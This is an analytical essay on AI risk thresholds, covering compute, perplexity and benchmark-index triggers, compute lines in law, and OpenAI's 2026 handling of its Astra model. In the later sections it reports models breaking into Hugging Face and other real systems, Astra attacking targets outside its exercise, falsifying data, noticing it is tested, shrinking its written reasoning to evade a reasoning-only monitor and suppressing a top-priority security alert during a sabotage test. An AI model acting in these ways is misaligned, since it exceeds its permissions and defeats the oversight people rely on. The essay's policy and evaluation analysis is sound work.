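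Some outsiders approve of acting early. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit devoted to preventing weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. But an organisation with that mission is easy to persuade, so its approval is weak evidence that a sceptical rival or legislator would be convinced.

Trials are better suited to persuading people who don't already agree. Before the wet-lab results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the results corrected this shared mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its respondents' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Even an ambiguous trial can therefore reduce disagreement,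 as long as people know what they expected beforehand.

The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. This works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. A company can usually do that if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded when a trial finds a danger six months later.

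## Compute and other general measures as triggers

The wet-lab trial took more than a year to study one capability, and it happened only because somebody thought to ask about biology. A developer or legislature can avoid both problems by tying the response to a general measure, a number that tends to change as models improve overall. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute. Two newer candidates are perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and indexes that combine many benchmark scores.

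General measures are inexpensive and hard for a company to dispute. Developers also know roughly how much training compute they will use before a run begins, and nobody has to guess which ability will turn out to be dangerous. But a compute figure isn't linked to any particular harm. A company that learns its model can coach novices through virology knows that it needs filters for biology. If it learns only that the model took 10²⁶ operations to train, it knows the model deserves a closer look, but not what to look for or which safeguard to build.

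### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple rule of thumb gives the compute of the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it processes. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

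A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The table applies the same formula to four real models, using the figures their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
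| Falcon 180B (TII, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for each token, so it needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1.

An outsider who knows what hardware a company used, and for how long, can check the compute figure it reports. For example, 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second need about 69 days to complete 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that ran those chips for 69 days but reported a tenth of that total would have to account for about two months of chip use.

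The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The compute for reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, has to be counted separately because the model must generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Whether reinforcement learning counts toward a legal threshold depends on how lawmakers wrote it.

### The lines in law

| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions | Status |
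|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Separate reporting for large computing clusters | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
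| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, after an amendment | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, test the model and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. If algorithms or hardware improve, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

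The American order set a second threshold for biology, a thousand times lower than the general one. A model trained on genetic sequences can be small and still be very good at designing proteins, so a threshold meant for chatbots would miss it. The government could set the lower threshold only because it had a particular danger in mind, and a general measure is supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

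A badly placed compute threshold does less damage when it triggers only disclosure. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but different requirements. SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe and build in a way to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 mainly makes them publish their plans and report incidents.

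SB 53 counts compute from reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as the original training run. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, if they cost more than $5 million to produce. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law.

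Company frameworks don't generally use compute thresholds. OpenAI uses the legal ones to decide which models its Frontier Governance Framework covers, but its Preparedness Framework has none, so a model below every legal threshold could still reach that framework's High or Critical level.

### How models got better below the line

A fixed compute threshold rests on the assumption that a given number of operations produces a given level of capability. Developers have undermined that assumption in several ways.

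Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In its 2025 work on the AI research threshold, Anthropic estimated a 2.8-fold gain each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10²⁴ three years later, since 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8 is about 22. A model as capable as those the 2023 executive order was written to catch could then be trained with less than half the compute that triggers the European presumption. The 2.8 figure is uncertain, but even a somewhat different rate would make a fixed compute threshold outdated within a few years.

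Reinforcement learning changed how much capability each training operation adds. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3's training had used only a third of the operations needed to reach the European threshold, and the reinforcement learning added few more. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning operations, but this doesn't solve the problem because they get the same weight as operations used to train on web pages.

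Models can also use more computation when they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10¹⁶. If a user generates a hundred such attempts and keeps the best, the total is about 10¹⁸. This extra computation may make the answer to a hard problem much better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

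Distillation has a similar effect. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations, which is below any threshold for general-purpose models, even if a much larger teacher model generated the tokens. The recitals of the EU AI Act address part of this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the data takes much less computation than training the teacher.

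In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run, and often far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. The disclosure is the strongest evidence yet against the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which lawmakers chose to identify frontier models.

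The disclosure doesn't prove that those models fall outside SB 53. California counts the compute used in the original training run and all later training, and a per-run figure may omit some of it. A developer also still has some duties under the law if any of its models is above the threshold. A model well below 10²⁶ can still be above 10²⁵, so the European presumption may cover most of those models.

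### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the number grows at a constant percentage rate, roughly 50 to 80 models would be above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold at the end of 2026.

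The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is much less certain. In early 2025 the clearest case was xAI's Grok 3, and Kumar and Manning expected between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. Developers rarely publish their training compute any more, so outsiders estimate it from hardware, prices and performance. McCandlish said people tend to overestimate the training compute of Anthropic's models. If they make the same mistake with other companies, the counts for both thresholds are too high.

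Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model dangerous enough to cover in 2025 would no longer be covered by 2028 because somebody else had trained a bigger one.

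### The dispute over compute as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available way to identify models that deserve a regulator's attention. It correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares small companies and universities from regulatory scrutiny. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to trigger a notification and closer testing, with the test results, rather than compute alone, determining which safeguards a model needs. They also advised regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

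Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, an AI company that competes with larger developers. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they make it bigger, but not which abilities will appear at a given size. Hooker also listed small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a fifth of the compute, by the formula above. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

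Both sides expected a fixed number to become outdated, but they disagree about whether a crude filter is good enough in the meantime. The answer depends on which mistakes the filter makes. Flagging harmless models is acceptable because later tests will clear them, but missing a dangerous model is much worse because it won't be tested further.

In 2024 the compute threshold mostly erred harmlessly, by flagging models that didn't need scrutiny. It was unlikely to miss a highly capable model, because nearly all the most capable models were also the largest. It later missed DeepSeek-R1 and the Claude models of 2026, so Hooker's forecast has held up better for the 10²⁶ threshold. Heim and Koessler's advice to keep updating the threshold would have helped, but California and New York both enacted the 2023 number.

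Updating the compute threshold is hard because two trends call for opposite changes. Companies are training more large models every year, so a regulator that wants to review only a few dozen has to raise the threshold. But developers also need less compute to reach the same ability, so a regulator that wants to keep covering models with a dangerous ability has to lower it. By the estimate above, the threshold would have had to fall more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026 to do this. The lower threshold would also have covered many older, weaker models that had used their compute less efficiently.

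### Benchmark indexes

A general measure can instead start from what models do. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score on the benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should get 27 percent, one at 150 should get 73 percent, and one at 170 should get 95 percent. Going from 170 to 180 would add only three percentage points, so the benchmark is nearly saturated for models at that level. The index can still separate the strongest models if it includes harder benchmarks.

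A capability index reflects better algorithms, reinforcement learning and extra computation when the model is used, all of which a compute threshold misses or undercounts. It can also give some advance warning. The frontier has recently been rising by about 16.6 points a year, according to an Epoch figure cited in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. If that continued, a trigger set ten points above today's best model would leave about seven months to prepare.

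But nobody can calculate the score until the model exists, so it lacks the main advantage of compute. Like any test result, it also depends on elicitation. And a single number doesn't show the mix of abilities that produced it. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at biology can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths, although only the second might help someone make a weapon. None of the laws above uses an index as an automatic trigger. The closest provision lets the European Commission consider benchmark results when it designates a model below the compute threshold.

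### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures the model as it stands after pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the token's surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. The average surprisal over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining reduces. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that surprisal is also the minimum number of bits needed to store a token so that someone with the same model can recover it. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well.

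Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and their average is 2, so the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

OpenAI first published such scores for its own models on 22 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so they can be below 1 even though perplexity cannot. If the scores are comparable, the newest models need about a fifth fewer bits to store the same text.

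### OpenAI's proposal

The scores came with an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a good predictor on a very large body of text. If he is right, progress in prediction should give warning of new abilities that nobody has named. He expected more "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He admitted that he didn't know what they would be and that companies "may not be testing for them today", in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

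Perplexity also avoids one of the main problems with compute because it measures the result of pretraining. A model that reaches the same quality with a tenth of the operations gets the same score. A METR researcher, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Perplexity may also be less vulnerable to sandbagging. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when they are being tested, but pretraining directly penalises poor predictions on every token.

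On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a policy proposal. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as a shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

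The proposal gives no number for that threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also doesn't specify who would check that companies comply or what would happen if one did not. Pachocki offered his range of 0.68 to 0.7 as a forecast of when new abilities will appear, not as a limit. He was a little more specific about what would let developers continue, and gave the example of a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for something OpenAI presented as a starting point, but the proposal lacks two of the five parts of a threshold, the level and the decider, so a company could endorse it today without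 changing its plans.

Any number would also need a common unit. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models each need 500 bits to store the same 1,000 characters. If one company divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the first reports 2.5 bits per token and the second 2. Bits per character would be a fairer unit, since both models need 0.5. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy to make. Companies would still need to agree on the text, which has to be new to every model. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of such text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

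### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason before answering. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A perplexity limit that might work well in 2027 would therefore have been nearly useless in 2024.

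Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The table shows his figures for the first drawback, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), alongside scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

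| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure becomes the standard, but OpenAI's own scores support Kaplan's first objection.

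Data can partly show how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on the Epoch index depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this type were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a 95 percent range from 35 to 75 percent. A cap would therefore slow progress substantially but fall far short of stopping it.

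The true slowdown could well be smaller. Ivanov included only models that already reasoned before answering, so his trend leaves out the jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. In Kaplan's figures, that jump alone added 15.5 points. Also, if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would move people and chips to methods the cap didn't cover. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over to the leading closed models in that situation.

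Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would catch more, but the last two are specific capabilities that companies would have to name and test. They would face the same difficulty Anthropic has had in measuring the pace of research.

Another objection applies to any limit on individual models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that companies would keep developing better algorithms while they respected the limit. If somebody then lifted the limit, or a rival stole the algorithms and ignored it, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once. He would rather cap compute. A cap on a company's total computing power would slow its experiments as well as its final training runs, whereas the compute thresholds now in law apply only to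 the training of particular models.

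## Thresholds crossed before the response was ready

A threshold is overtaken when a model reaches it before the test meant to detect this, the response meant to follow, or the institution meant to act is ready. The classifiers and security controls were ready when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the threshold was not overtaken, even if the model had reached it.

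Whether a response is late depends on when the framework requires it. At the High level, OpenAI needs its safeguards before release, so it can hold a model back while it finishes them. At the Critical level, it needs them during development, so it can't wait for a test to detect the capability, because by then the model already has it and staff are already working with it. If the response isn't ready, the company has to stop work while it creates one, as OpenAI had promised in 2025. Stopping can make up for the missing plan, but only if the company actually does it.

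### Astra, from suspicion to release

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI later described this pause as a response to the incident, so little credit for it should go to the Critical threshold.

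On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

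On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra projects also remained paused, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The system alerted the safety, security and research teams if it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

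On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, meant for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra itself Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, this restriction would also hinder some legitimate work by people defending their systems. The release came 27 days after the public warning.

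### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that testers had given it, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

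OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI had also retired two of its tests for the High level because models had saturated them. The new test was close to being overtaken too, since some of its material dated from the same summer in which OpenAI needed the answer.

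Experts at OpenAI then tested Astra against a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra succeeded against both. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

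In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by developing attacks on "many" hardened critical systems or by carrying out a novel attack from a high-level goal. Two successes in OpenAI's laboratory and none against Irregular's fully hardened targets are weak evidence for "many", although the second route doesn't require a particular number. A company that wanted to stay at High could have argued that the evidence was insufficient. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which counts in its favour. But by then it had restarted its large run and was ready to release the model, so the rating was much less of a setback than it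 would have been in early August.

### What the 2025 framework required

The table compares the OpenAI framework of April 2025 with what the company did.

| The April 2025 text | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding | Strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release from February 2026, but added much of the isolation and monitoring after the July incident |
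| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of its new controls and held its largest run, but continued smaller-scale training |
| Put safeguards in place that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August, and moved projects into more secure environments over the following weeks |
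| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced the rewrite 11 days after saying it could not rule out Critical |

OpenAI slowed development and stopped parts of it, but did not halt it. It can still argue that it followed the framework's wording, which requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and "extreme caution" and extra safeguards when the company forecasts that one will. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified the safeguards. It could also argue that a literal halt would have stopped the tests it needed to find out how dangerous Astra was.

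This reading makes the duty to halt depend on when the company finishes its assessment, although Astra was just as dangerous before OpenAI confirmed the rating. In biology, OpenAI had also for a year treated models as High when it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same default at Critical, the halt would have begun on 7 August and lasted until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI could easily have defended continuing to evaluate Astra during that time, because testing does not make a model more capable. Smaller-scale training is harder to reconcile with a "halt", even if it was partly meant to check the safeguards.

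As the last row of the table shows, OpenAI had expected to rewrite the document before any model reached Critical but did not. When it released Astra, it was still quoting the April 2025 definition of the threshold.

Fortune (2025) reported when the framework came out that it also let OpenAI consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, show that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not use this exception to release Astra, arguing instead that the safeguards were good enough.

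### Whether the safeguards were good enough

The safeguards had to address both human misuse and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. The evidence on misuse was fairly encouraging. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside organisations also tried to get past the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

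OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment to guard against unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer. To test alignment, it gave models extremely hard cyber tasks and planted a tempting target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in about 55 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a less reassuring result with a different simulation. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in an environment that appeared to have accidental internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (about 12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this influenced its actions. The result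 is less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real.

The same doubt applies to good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

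Monitoring is supposed to catch the failures that alignment doesn't prevent, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. When testers asked the models to control the form or content of that reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent. Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute estimated its time horizon on mathematics problems solved this way at about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

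In another test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor could see only its reasoning. Astra then wrote less reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI's production system sees both, so it is much stronger than a system that reads only reasoning. But when testers told Astra to sabotage simulated OpenAI services without getting caught, it sometimes kept the production system from raising the highest-priority alert, which summons the security team.

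OpenAI released the model because it judged the gain in alignment more important than the loss in monitorability. That may be correct, but evidence of alignment comes partly from reading a model's reasoning, and this evidence becomes weaker as the model gains control over what it writes. OpenAI had no response ready for this threshold. It promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but did not say what the limit was.

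### Whether the framework worked

On 7 August OpenAI described the framework as a guide for spotting progress and then planning what to do "as those capabilities emerge". It compared the Astra decision with June 2025, when it set out extra safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. The framework worked well as that kind of guide. The tests gave a warning, and OpenAI acted 25 days before it confirmed the rating, accepting delays to valuable research.

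Some outsiders were also encouraged. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calling the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

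In 2025, before Astra, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The post also criticized the new text for hardly mentioning forecasting, whereas the 2023 version had suggested that OpenAI would predict when its models would cross a threshold and prepare in time. Its third objection was that a duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk doesn't specify how much assurance is enough, because the same words could describe the right safeguards for any dangerous capability.

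All three complaints proved relevant. OpenAI still hadn't specified the Critical response almost 16 months after publishing the framework. When it declared Astra ready for release, it said that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI had not written a Critical standard before it had a model waiting, so outsiders had no earlier standard to check this claim against. The company wrote the requirements, applied them and judged the result within a few weeks, which is what setting a threshold in advance is meant to avoid.

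Much of what OpenAI installed that summer did not depend on details of Astra. Keeping risky experiments off the internet, isolating model-written code, and monitoring every training run that uses tools were sensible for any model with strong cyber skills. The threshold gave warning in February, when OpenAI began treating a model as High for cyber attacks, and OpenAI had warned in 2025 that such a model might get past its isolation and monitoring. It would be unfair to expect a complete plan for abilities that no model had yet shown, but OpenAI could have built most of these protections before the July incident.

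The government's response was not ready either. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, the administration had only just briefed selected companies on its voluntary review process. Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would carry it out, or what the government hoped to learn. OpenAI had no public procedure for asking an outside authority to decide whether Astra was safe to release.

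### Anthropic's undefined upper levels

Anthropic's policy had a similar gap. It described ASL-3 in detail but left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. This made some sense, since nobody knew what those models would be like, and a detailed plan might have committed the company to the wrong safeguards. But those levels were also the most likely to require a pause or government help. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, before it had to meet an ASL-4 standard, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

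Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". Anthropic published a 186-page report on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's warning. According to Axios, the company held that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. That summer, its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests after staff accidentally gave them internet access.

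Changing the policy early gave Anthropic one clear advantage, because it could explain its reasons when no particular model was waiting for approval. OpenAI had to reinterpret "halt" while Astra was in development. But Anthropic avoided having models overtake its upper levels partly by withdrawing those levels first, which left outsiders without a standard to judge it by. In OpenAI's case, anyone can compare its conduct in August with a sentence it published 16 months earlier and see where they differ.

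OpenAI's slowdown was partial and lasted weeks, which is too little to show whether a less careful rival would have taken the lead during a longer one. It therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right about pausing alone.

### How much lead time each response needs

A company can put some responses in place after an alarm, but it has to start others before the dangerous model exists. The table gives rough estimates, based mainly on what happened with Astra.

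| Response | Lead time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping risky work | Hours or days | OpenAI stopped some research runs immediately after the July incident |
| Isolation and monitoring | More than five weeks | The large run restarted 38 days after OpenAI announced its role in the incident, and some smaller runs were still waiting |
| Outside testing | Probably months | Apollo had three days, and the UK institute could not complete its agentic tests of monitorability |
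| Resistance to jailbreaks | Six months or more | OpenAI improved its cyber safeguards over several releases from February |
| Alignment training | Most of a model's development | Astra's improvements began with the choice of pretraining data |
| Government review | More than two months | The executive order dates from 2 June, and basic questions remained open in August |
| Security against the most capable states | Years, if a company can achieve it at all | RAND considered it impossible at present |

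The first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber attacks came out in February, and by 6 August the company could no longer rule out Critical. The High level therefore gave between five and six months' warning. That was enough time to build isolation and monitoring, and perhaps to make the model resist jailbreaks, but not to build security against hostile states. Alignment training fits in that time only if the company starts it by default, because it can't change the data a finished model learned from. If a response takes longer than the interval between two levels, a forecast or an earlier level has to trigger it.

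Stopping development is the quickest response, but it also needs some preparation. Before an emergency, a company has to decide which work counts as development, which safety tests may continue, and what evidence will allow it to resume. OpenAI decided these questions project by project in August, so some of the delay came from designing the rules for the pause.

OpenAI has started earlier on biology, and its system card describes preparations for the Critical level. The company is developing four detailed scenarios, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and is drawing up a list of possible safeguards. It has not yet published a standard, but it is doing this work while Astra still scores below the alarm mark on all four of the tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. The closest result was 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, almost identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's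 score.

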